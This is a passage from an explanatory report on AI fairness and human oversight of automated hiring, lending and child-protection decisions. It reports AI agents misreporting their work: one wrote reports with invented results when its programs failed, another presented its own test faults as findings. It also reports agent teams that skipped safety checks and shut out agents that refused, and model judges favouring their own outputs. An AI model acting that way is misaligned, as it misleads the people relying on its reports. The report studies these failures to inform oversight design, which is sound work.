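- Authority: deciding who bears a burden belongs to someone who answers to the people affected.

A better model would weaken the argument from capability, and using a checker with different faults would answer the argument from independence, but neither would affect the argument from authority.

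### Agents told to be fair across skin tones

Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026), in *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, tested whether AI agents could carry out a fairness instruction from someone with little technical knowledge. The two agents, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero, write and refine machine-learning programs on their own. Each received more than 17,000 skin images with skin tone labels and had to build a program that distinguishes malignant lesions from benign ones. The researchers wrote four versions of the request, each more detailed than the last:

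1. A dermatologist asks for a classifier in everyday language.
2. The dermatologist adds an instruction to "be fair towards skin tone".
3. The request also names a measure. The gap in AUC between light and dark skin should be as small as possible without lowering overall performance.
4. The request also suggests techniques, such as giving some groups more weight in training.

AUC is the chance that a program scores a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

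The researchers ran each agent seven times on each version and tested the programs on 656 other images. Every program's AUC was at least 10 points below that of three dermatologists who classified the same images. One of three programs written by human experts was far fairer than any the agents wrote. The agents' results also varied much more from run to run.

The code helps explain why the instructions failed. When AIDE was told only to be fair, its programs never used the skin tone column. When the request named a measure, three of seven programs correctly tracked the gap and tried to reduce it. When it suggested techniques, all seven did, often by reweighting images according to how common each skin tone was. This didn't make the programs fairer, because they were often close to guessing on the darkest skin, and the extra weight did not help them tell those lesions apart. MLZero, given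 the general instruction, reweighted malignant and benign cases, which had nothing to do with skin tone.

Because of a bug in AIDE, in some runs no program worked, yet the agent still wrote reports with invented results. A doctor who read only the agent's summary might not have noticed the failure. Richter and colleagues had to repair AIDE to make sure its programs ran.

The agents used OpenAI models from 2025, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, so the study can't show how current models would perform. It also covered only one medical task, with limited computing time. The agents had to build something to meet a stated goal, which is different from judging whether a gap is acceptable.

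### Language models against conventional methods

In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared eight conventional ways of reducing bias with eight that rely on a language model, using records on income, reoffending and credit. The conventional methods used all the training data, while the language model, GPT-4o-mini, was given 16 example cases in its prompt. The researchers varied these examples, for instance by balancing the groups or changing some of the outcomes.

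On average, the conventional methods produced a 48% smaller gap in selection rates and 11% higher accuracy. The researchers then tried GPT-5 and three other stronger models on the income data. The conventional methods still did significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons.

Earlier studies had found language models fairer, partly because they used test data with equal numbers of each group and outcome. When Li and colleagues switched to the natural mix, the language models' average gap in selection rates more than doubled, so a company that relied on the balanced tests would have expected much fairer decisions than it got.

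This is a good reason not to have a language model score loan applicants from a handful of examples. It is weaker evidence about judgment, because a caseworker who had seen only 16 old files would probably also do worse than a statistical model trained on thousands. A language model could instead choose a conventional method and run it.

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FairAgent*, describe a web tool that does this:

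1. The user uploads a dataset, and a language model suggests which attributes are sensitive, what to predict, which fairness measure to use and how to reduce bias.
2. The tool cleans the data, fills in missing values and trains an ordinary model for comparison.
3. It trains a fairer model and adjusts the settings until the gap is close to the user's limit, while keeping accuracy as high as it can.

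Dai and colleagues set the limit on the fairness gap at 0.05, with a tolerance of 0.01. They tried five language models, two datasets, two fairness measures and two training methods, and all 40 final gaps fell within the tolerance. But meeting the limit did not guarantee an accurate model, since in one of the 40, accuracy on the law school data was only 72.5%, compared with about 90% in the others.

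Users can override any of FairAgent's suggestions, but the system is intended for people without deep technical expertise, who may have little basis for doing so. If they accept every suggestion, the language model's output determines which groups are compared and what counts as fair, even though nobody decided to give it that role.

### Newer models and open-ended work

More recent evidence comes from outside fairness research. Epoch AI, a research group, gives models tasks from its own work and grades them by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that involve judgment.

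In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. An agent auditing a lender could report a fault in its own test as a disparity. People make this mistake too, as Morla and colleagues did in the draft where a faulty comparison produced an apparent disparity.

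Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the employee standard. These results are more relevant than those for 2025 models because they describe current systems, but they are less direct because Epoch's test was not about fairness.

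The evidence favors caution about letting a model settle a contested disparity unsupervised, but models are improving quickly. Epoch has already dropped one charting task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. A fully capable model would by definition judge at least as well as a person, so limited capability would no longer be a reason to require human judgment. Even now, the strength of that reason depends on who would judge instead, and human reviewers often judge badly.

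### Whether a model shares the faults it checks

Adding checkers helps only to the extent that they fail in different ways. Suppose a screening system wrongly rejects 100 applicants, and a checker finds 80 of those mistakes. A second checker that is equally good but has unrelated weaknesses would find 16 of the remaining 20, leaving 4. If both checkers have the same weaknesses, the second finds none of the 20.

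Companies already use language models to judge the work of other models, and researchers have found systematic errors in these judges. Some favor an answer because of its position or length. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) discusses self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own output over that of other models. Using a different judge may not solve the problem, because a judge can also favor a particular family of models, according to *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026). Self-preference is also hard to measure because a model's own answer may actually be better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out.

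More capable AI judges are not necessarily less biased. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which better reasoning models showed stronger judging biases. The paper proposes that a different model should check the judge's reasoning as well as its verdict.

Combining several judges is a common precaution, but it reduces only the errors that differ between them, not the errors they share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gives an example of shared errors. When model judges rated how wordy a text was, their ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. The model judges' ratings of another model's behavior also tended to match that model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same behavior did not.

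Most of this research is about the quality of text, but it may also be relevant to discrimination. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), five models explained their decisions about different demographic groups with different amounts of detail, hedging and positive language. Changing the prompt did not significantly reduce these differences. A judge that favors longer explanations might therefore approve decisions about one group more readily. Neither study tested this, but an auditor who uses a model as a judge would need to rule it out.

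A dedicated checker can still be useful. In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write code for decisions such as who qualifies for social benefits. Telling every agent in a team to be fair produced more biased code than telling none. The researchers added a separate fairness monitor, which listed the facts each task required and treated all others as off limits. The monitor reduced bias by 65% compared with a single programming agent. The result is encouraging, but the experiments with teams and the monitor used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old.

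### Agents that leave the checking to others

A model that checks its work when alone may not do so in a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

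The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose between treating enough patients and staying within the budget. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 of them. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be $1,445, which was over budget.

With three of the five models, a team of one manager and eight programmers built software that caught far fewer cases than a single agent's software. The difference was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, and about 35 for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. For the other two models it was 5 points or less. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company can't assume that a model will behave as well in a team as it does alone, or that a more capable model will avoid the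 problem.

The researchers attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent keeps to its own part and none takes responsibility for the whole. Teams tested the finished software less often, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to fix it when they did. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less on the news task. Another Claude model labeled these behaviors, and it knew how each run had turned out. The researchers told it to rely only on evidence in the transcripts, but knowing the outcomes could still have influenced its labels.

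Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any part of it.

An agent that objects may also have little influence. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents consulting tasks based on US enforcement cases. One task, to increase a regional bank's profits, was based on a case of discriminatory lending. Overall, the teams' proposals served the client's business goals better than a single agent's did, but complied less with the ethical standards in the model's training. When some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on.

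Srinivasan and colleagues found that the teams did better when one member had both the responsibility and the power to act, which supports part of the fifth premise of the argument for human judgment. But that member was also a model, so the results do not show that it has to be a person.

The argument from independence would still partly apply to a fully capable model. Such a model would have no faults to share with the system it checked, but to know that, a company would need evidence from another source, such as a statistical test, a model with different training or a person. People can share a system's faults too, for example if the managers whose ratings trained a hiring system also review its decisions.

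### Who has the authority to decide

Even if separate checks confirmed that a model judged perfectly, it might still have no right to decide how much unfairness people should tolerate. The test in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), for example, counts a language model as fair if the gap in selection rates is within a tolerance set by whoever commissions the audit. Measuring the gap well does not give an auditor the right to set the tolerance.

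One reply is that people already delegate such decisions through rules. A legislature sets a tax rate, and software calculates the bills without an official approving each one. A lender's board could adopt a policy on disparities after consulting the people affected, and a model could apply it. The authority would come from the board, even if nobody reviewed the individual cases.

An AI system can apply a board's policy when the policy specifies what to do. For example, if the policy is to hold all rejections when the impact ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96, the model has almost nothing to decide. A policy of correcting unjustified disparities fairly would leave the model to choose the measure, decide what counts as a justification and pick who loses, because the board never made those choices. Ordinary software can't follow such a vague instruction, but a language model can, which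 makes it easier for a board to avoid making them.

Judges apply vague rules, as a model would, but judges give reasons, higher courts can overturn their rulings, and legislatures can change the law in response. A company could allow appeals against a model's decisions too, but then whoever hears the appeals would have the final say.

A harder objection is that accountability is only a means to good decisions. Voters and courts need power over officials because officials make mistakes and favor their friends. If a model did neither, the people affected might be better off with it than with an official they could remove. But the objection assumes people agree on what a good decision is. Two people can accept the same facts and still disagree about whether equal selection rates or equal error rates matter more. Using a model to choose between them would impose one view on people who had no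 way to replace the model.

It also has to be clear who is accountable. In a blog post, the law student Anita Srinivasan (2026) argues that emerging liability rules assume a single AI agent, while many systems now divide a request among agents from different companies. A rejected borrower might struggle to find out which company's agent chose the threshold.

The argument from authority would therefore still hold if a model were fully capable, but it requires less human involvement than some of its supporters want. People have to adopt the policy, remain able to change it, and decide the questions it leaves open, but they do not have to approve every decision.

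### An impact ratio of 0.74 at 2 a.m.

For example, an online lender might use a system that approves and rejects loans around the clock. At 2 a.m., an AI agent runs a scheduled check on the past week's decisions. The system approved 50% of applicants in group A (500 of 1,000) and 37% in group B (148 of 400). The impact ratio is therefore 0.74, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (z is about 4.4).

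By the time staff arrive at 8 a.m., another 150 people from group A and 60 from group B will have applied. At the current rates, the system would approve 75 applicants from group A and 22 from group B. Matching group A's rate would mean approving 30 from group B, or 8 more.

| Action until 8 a.m. | Who loses | Whether staff can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the system running | About 8 people in group B, if the whole gap is a mistake | Partly. Staff can reopen rejections, but some people may already have taken a more expensive loan elsewhere |
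| Pause all decisions | All 210 applicants wait, including 97 whom the system would have approved | Mostly. Staff can restart the system, but can't help someone who needed the money that night |
| Hold only the rejections | The other 113 applicants wait for an answer | Almost entirely, although the lender would still make any loans that the system had wrongly approved |
| Lower group B's threshold | The lender and the extra borrowers, if they can't repay | Poorly. The lender can't easily take back money it has paid out |

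Leaving the system running is also a choice, and it puts the whole risk on group B, while pausing it spreads a smaller burden over everyone. Holding only the rejections is even better in this case, because people the system approves get their money on time and nobody receives a rejection that staff may have to withdraw.

To change the threshold, the agent would have to decide how far to narrow the gap between the groups and how to do it. Raising the ratio of approval rates to 0.8 would take about 2 more approvals in group B, while equalizing the rates would take 8. The agent could also equalize the rates by rejecting about 20 more people in group A. Using separate thresholds for protected groups could itself lead to a claim of intentional discrimination.

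A capable agent might make some of these questions unnecessary by finding the cause. Suppose a recent update made the system treat weekly pay as monthly pay, and weekly pay is more common in group B. The agent could correct this plain error by restoring the previous version, and staff could reverse the change in the morning. But if the agent finds that the system favors applicants with savings, and that people in group B have less saved, then how much savings should count is partly a question about how much risk the lender should accept and who should pay for it. Unless the lender already has a rule on this, the agent should leave the threshold alone and hold the rejections until staff arrive.

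Holding decisions is a safe choice here only because most borrowers can wait six hours. If a hospital used similar software to decide which emergency patients to treat first, patients could die whether the hospital paused a biased system or left it running. The hospital would need someone on duty at 2 a.m. who could take over.

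## Whether human reviewers correct biased systems

A human reviewer helps only if they can tell when the system is wrong and would decide better. In experiments on hiring and lending, reviewers mostly passed on the system's bias. Child protection workers, however, often overrode faulty scores, and newer field studies suggest that they decide better with an algorithm's advice than without it.

### Hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany

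The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist a discriminatory system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). First, 528 members of the public played applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained a "fair" version of the software to predict the results from age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

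Next, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third decided alone, a third saw grades from the fair AI, and a third saw grades from the generic one. The researchers told those who saw grades which AI had produced them, and warned that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed.

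The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those who decided without AI favored women and Germans. Among those who used the fair AI, the gender bias disappeared but the nationality bias remained, while those who used the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians.

The reviewers did not follow either version of the recommendations closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, even though most of them would have earned more by following every recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the result to algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

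Software advice that reviewers mostly ignore can still reverse a bias if it always favors the same group. Suppose reviewers choose between a man and a woman 100 times and pick the man 48 times. If the software persuades them to pick the man five more times, they will have chosen 53 men and 47 women.

Participants' own preferences also affected their choices. Both Germans and Italians tended to prefer people of their own nationality. This effect was just as strong with either AI as without one, even when nationality had been removed from the software.

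In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, the professionals saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. The Commission's EU Policy Lab concludes in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

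Even a careful reviewer in the experiment had little chance to do better than that, because reviewers saw the same few facts about each applicant as the software did.

### Résumé screening with a biased AI

Reviewers followed the machine much more closely in an experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues (*No Thoughts Just AI*, 2025). They recruited 575 people online in the United States and analyzed 1,526 screening decisions from the 528 who provided usable data. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White men, two were equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and the fifth was unqualified. Anyone who rejected the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

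Participants first decided without AI, then with recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers simulated the recommendations. They based the moderate bias on tests of real language models, and in the severe condition they recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Some participants saw recommendations that matched stereotypes about who does high-status work, and others saw the reverse. For high-status jobs, the results were:

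| Recommendations | How often the AI favored White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias toward White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias toward White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants resisted the AI's bias only when it was severe, and then only a little. Distrusting the AI did not reduce its influence much. Among participants who called the recommendations poor, a severe bias against White candidates for high-status jobs still made them about 45% less likely to favor those candidates.

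The task made it easy to go along with the AI. The four qualified candidates were equally good, so the résumés gave participants no reason to prefer either group, and they could follow the recommendation without choosing anyone worse. The experiment does not show whether an experienced recruiter would reject a strong candidate because software recommended a weaker one. Participants were not professional recruiters, and nobody got or lost a job. The researchers also discarded about a third of the decisions, some because participants chose the unqualified candidate and others because of an error in the recommendations.

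Some participants took an implicit association test before screening, and the others took it afterward. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures when, for example, "White" and "high status" share a key. Employers already use such tests in bias training. Taking the test first made participants up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job.

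This is weak evidence that the test helps. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect that depended on the job's status, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. People's scores on the test did not predict their choices. If the effect is real, it may come from thinking about stereotypes just before deciding, in which case a simpler reminder might work as well.

### Call screeners in Allegheny County

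The best-known evidence in favor of human reviewers comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports possible neglect there, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate the family. In August 2016, the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses government records to estimate the risk that a child will later enter foster care and shows the screener a score from 1 to 20. For the highest scores, an investigation is the default, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to override it.

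For a time, a technical fault made the tool miscalculate some scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that screeners saw with the ones they should have seen. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners sent almost 60% for investigation if the score was too low, and around 30% otherwise. When the tool wrongly made an investigation the default, they followed it 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all default cases. They were worse at correcting scores that were too high than scores that were too low, except at the top of the scale.

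These overrides seem to have been sound. Among investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators offered services in more than half of those whose scores were too low, but in only 15% of the others.

However, the screeners may not have noticed that the scores were wrong. Screeners who relied on the phone call and the family's records and paid little attention to the score would have made the same decisions. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the correct ones. So the study is better evidence that people can make sound judgments on their own than that they can detect a machine's mistakes.

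In 2022, a second study reported that screeners had also narrowed a racial gap. The county then supplied corrected data, and the researchers repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

| | Black children selected for investigation | White children selected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
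| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The screeners' decisions were much less unequal than the tool's would have been, but barely less unequal than before the tool arrived, so the screeners mainly prevented the tool from widening the gap. The comparison with the tool depends on the assumed cutoff, which would have led to investigations of 58% of all children, more than the screeners' decisions did.

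The original study had also found the tool alone 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the screeners, but in the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data can show which is better.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They instead compared decisions before and after the tool's introduction, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. The gap between Black and White families' investigation rates fell by 3.3 percentage points, from about 11. The gap in how often children were soon removed from home fell by 1.7 percentage points, or almost half.

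The improvement was mostly among high-risk cases, where the tool made investigation the default. This suggests that the tool partly corrected the screeners, whereas the 2022 study had emphasized how the screeners corrected the tool. Both could be true, because a tool that would produce larger disparities than screeners if it decided every case could still prompt them to investigate dangerous situations in White families that they would otherwise have missed. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found no significant change in racial disparities overall, but investigations of high-risk cases rose slightly more for White children.

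Two of the 2026 study's three authors helped develop the tool. The study also compares outcomes before and after the tool's introduction, so its results could partly reflect other reforms. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) attributes smaller racial differences to the tool together with "surrounding policy and practice changes". For removals, the researchers partly addressed this problem by using abuse reports, which the county must always investigate, as a comparison group. Critics still doubt that the tool is fair. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023) warns that an unfair high-risk flag can start a long fight for custody. The county still uses the tool, which its page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes as supporting professional judgment without replacing it.

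### A randomized trial in Colorado

A trial in a Colorado county provides stronger evidence, because the families whose risk scores workers could see were chosen at random. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills 2025, revised February 2026) describes the trial, which followed 4,681 children. Teams of about five workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. When they could see a score, which was similar to Allegheny's, they were free to ignore it.

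Access to the score reduced later hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, from about 17 per 100 children to 13. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but a broader index of harm improved significantly. The teams chose better which families to investigate, without investigating more families overall or more of those with high scores.

The algorithm summarized a family's past contact with the agency but had no information about the new allegation. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score saved workers from searching through that history and let them concentrate on what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the score than the algorithm would have done alone. They could not test this directly, because letting the algorithm decide was neither legal nor practical.

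Teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-risk Black children than other low-risk children when they didn't have the score, but investigated both at similar rates when they did. However, the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Differences in harm between groups also shrank with the score, but that could be due to chance.

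### Why the results differ

Reviewers did better where they had relevant information that the system lacked.

| Study | What reviewers could add | Time and authority |
|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Almost nothing, since they saw the same facts as the software | Free choice |
| Wilson and colleagues | No evidence that favored either group of qualified candidates | Four minutes, free choice |
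| De-Arteaga and colleagues | The phone call and the correct records | Time to check the records, but a supervisor had to approve some overrides |
| Grimon and Mills | The new allegation | A team discussion and free choice |

This explanation fits the results but is untested, because no study varied these conditions one at a time. Feedback does not seem to account for the difference, since Allegheny's screeners did not learn what happened to the families either, as Rittenhouse and colleagues point out.

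Reviewers who have information, time and authority can still use them badly. American judges can read the case file, hear the defendant and reject an algorithm's recommendation. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites several studies in which judges often overrode recommendations to release people before trial, and treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same risk score.

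Automation bias is another risk. A reviewer may overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or follow bad advice despite evidence against it. Green reviews research that found both errors among experts and showed that training reduced the problem without eliminating it. Explanations of the machine's reasoning sometimes made people trust wrong advice more. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that time pressure and complex tasks increase automation bias, while having to answer for decisions reduces it. They add that researchers have found automation bias mostly in diagnostic tasks, such as monitoring a cockpit, and algorithm aversion mostly in predictions about what people will do.

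The child protection studies also differ from oversight of an autonomous system because the workers made every decision, with advice from the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it probably helped that Allegheny's screeners had learned to assess families before the tool existed, and they ask whether newer staff would do as well. Someone who reviews only the cases that an autonomous system refers to them may never get that practice.

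### What a single file cannot show

Even a skilled reviewer can't see a group disparity by looking at one case at a time. In the hiring example, the system rejected 400 people from group A and 550 from group B. A recruiter who checks 50 of those rejections will see about 21 from group A and 29 from group B. If 58% of the applicants came from group B, that split would show no disparity. The recruiter can't tell whether there is one without also counting the people the system accepted.

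Even with a random sample of all the applications, the recruiter would have to do a detector's work by hand to find the bias. A gap between 60% and 45% would be statistically significant at the usual threshold only with about 86 applications from each group, assuming the sample matched those rates exactly.

Reviewers can still reduce a disparity without noticing it if each mistake is visible in the individual case file. Suppose the groups are equally suitable and the system has wrongly rejected 120 people from group A and 240 from group B. If recruiters reopen every rejection and recognize every suitable applicant, the selection rates rise to 72% for group A and 69% for group B. Screeners in Allegheny could similarly have caught errors, because they could see a family's history in the records even if the faulty score had counted it as zero.

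Reviewing decisions one at a time doesn't reveal bias when either decision would be reasonable. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 borderline applicants, and the system accepts 60 from A and 40 from B. A reviewer could defend each decision, but the impact ratio is 0.67. Wilson and colleagues' experiment used only close choices like these. Any participant could justify interviewing two White candidates and one Black candidate, and the bias became visible only when the researchers compared hundreds of decisions.

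### Green's case against oversight rules

Green argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and material on two controversial risk assessment tools. They commonly treat a risky algorithm as acceptable because a person is involved. If people can't reliably catch the algorithm's errors, the requirement reassures the public without protecting anyone. Governments can then adopt systems they should have repaired or rejected.

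Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change a sentence, and the court's concerns about errors and bias still apply if it is allowed to.

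Green also argues that oversight rules shift blame to the least powerful people involved. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief called the case "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. But the chief and the companies had chosen to put the system into use, and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

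The later Colorado trial is good evidence that people can improve on an algorithm in some settings, which could suggest that Green was too pessimistic about reviewers. But Green had called it an open question how far better design could improve oversight. He wants agencies to produce such evidence for their own systems before relying on a reviewer, and success in one Colorado county would not show that a recruiter with four minutes can do the same.

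Another reply is that governments might have used the same flawed systems anyway, with nobody checking them. Green's examples show officials using human oversight to defend doubtful systems, but they can't show how many of those systems officials would otherwise have rejected. Green does not recommend removing the reviewers, and Wilson and colleagues would also keep people involved, because people can adapt, weigh moral considerations and answer for what they do.

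Neither reply answers the argument about blame. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), the Allegheny tool made screeners' decisions more complex and left them to reduce its biases. Even when reviewers succeed, the organization may have given front-line staff the extra work of correcting a system they did not choose. Green adds that effective reviewers would make it harder to oppose a system that is unjust even when it is accurate.

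His criticism applies to people who review individual decisions, whom he distinguishes from the institutions that govern a system. It therefore weakens the case for a human in the loop more than the fifth premise, which calls for someone with authority over the choices behind the system. The Detroit detective could have investigated the match more thoroughly but had no power to decide whether the police should use the technology.

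## How oversight can be arranged so that correction happens

An analyst can have the opposite problem from the Detroit detective. They may know that a system treats two groups differently but be unable to change any of its decisions. Correction depends on giving people with the relevant knowledge the power to act on it, or quick access to someone who can.

### Four places for human judgment

| Place | What the person has to know | Power the person needs | Failure it guards against |
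|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the measure and thresholds before launch | What the decision is for, and whom each kind of error harms | To fix the measure and tolerance in writing, and to refuse the launch | A vendor or engineer choosing by default, or after seeing the results |
| Reviewing single cases | Facts about the person that the system lacks | To reverse the decision | Mistakes visible in one file |
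| Investigating patterns | Results by group and position, what the system predicts, and from which data | To obtain records and run tests | Disparities that no single file reveals |
| Deciding to change or stop the system | The findings, and what would happen to people if the system stopped | To suspend, repair or withdraw it | Findings that nobody acts on |

Suppose the employer in the hiring example fills all four oversight roles. Before launch, its board decides that the software's rejection rates for suitable applicants may differ by no more than five percentage points between groups. A recruiter later reopens a rejection because the software did not recognize a foreign diploma. An analyst searches for similar cases and finds 39 more, mostly in group B. The head of personnel then suspends automatic rejections until the vendor repairs the fault. The recruiter alone would have secured an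 interview for one applicant but not the other 39, and the analyst alone could only have reported the problem.

Amsterdam's welfare experiment had people in all four places. The city chose a fairness measure, planned for an employee to check each flag, and compared the results by group, and an official with the power to stop the pilot did so. The Participation Council, which had objected earlier, could only advise. External advisers to Ofqual, the exam regulator, could also only advise, and Ofqual went ahead with its grading algorithm.

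Someone whose budget or reputation depends on a system is poorly placed to decide whether to stop it. Amsterdam's project manager wanted another year to improve Smart Check. The request may have been reasonable, but the city needed someone with less at stake to refuse it.

### What review costs and what a sample catches

The average pymetrics position drew about 2,400 applications. At five minutes each, reading them all takes 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. A random 5% sample contains 120 applications and takes 10 hours.

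Bommasani and colleagues called it infeasible to review thousands of applications per position by hand, but based on their totals, it seems expensive rather than impossible. Reading all 4.2 million applications would take 350,000 hours. Across 156 employers over four years, that averages about 560 hours per employer per year, less than a third of a full-time job, though large employers would need far more. A better objection is that manual review might correct little, since reviewers in experiments often passed on the software's bias.

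A sample is good at finding common mistakes and bad at finding rare ones:

| Wrong decisions among 2,400 applications | Chance that a 5% sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 72 | 98% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 2 | 10% |

If reviewers find no mistakes in the sample, they can be 95% confident that the whole pile contains fewer than about 60, but only if they would recognize any mistake they saw.

The same sample is too small to reveal most group disparities. It might contain 60 people from each group, but a gap between 60% and 45% needs about 86 from each to reach statistical significance. A detector can count all 2,400 decisions without anyone reading a file.

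Reading applications becomes more useful once the detector has found a gap. In the hiring example, the employer could not tell whether the system was rejecting suitable members of group B more often than suitable members of group A. Suppose recruiters spend their 10 hours reading 60 rejected applications from each group. About 18 of those from group A would be suitable. Of those from group B, about 10 would be suitable if the system rejected suitable people at the same rate in both groups, and about 26 if it rejected them at a higher rate in group B. Chance is unlikely to hide the difference between 10 and 26.

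This works only if the files contain enough to judge suitability and the recruiters judge both groups alike. Hiding names and the system's scores would help. It would still give weaker evidence than hiring some of the rejected applicants and seeing how they did, but it would cost much less.

Reviewers also need enough time for each file. At five minutes a file, one person can read 96 files in an eight-hour day. The loan-servicing reviewer with three hundred proposals a day would need two colleagues and a little overtime. An organization that assigns that load to one person is in effect choosing to have most files reviewed only briefly.

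### What the law requires and leaves open

| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves open | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Developers look for bias in their data and act on it | Which measure to use and how large a gap to accept | December 2, 2027 for hiring, credit and welfare |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Developers make it possible for people to oversee and stop the system | How long oversight should last | Same |
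| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organizations using the system appoint capable overseers | How many cases each overseer may handle | Same |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organizations protect people from solely automated decisions | What to do about differences between groups | In force since May 2018 |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers obtain a yearly bias audit | What to do about a bad result | Enforced since July 2023 |

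The AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it. Its rules for high-risk systems, which cover most uses in hiring, credit, education and welfare, were due to apply on August 2, 2026. Because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for high-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices.

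A provider that has lawfully put a type of system on the market before the deadline can keep selling that type afterward without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A vendor might therefore hesitate to redesign a biased hiring tool, because the redesign could bring the tool under the Act.

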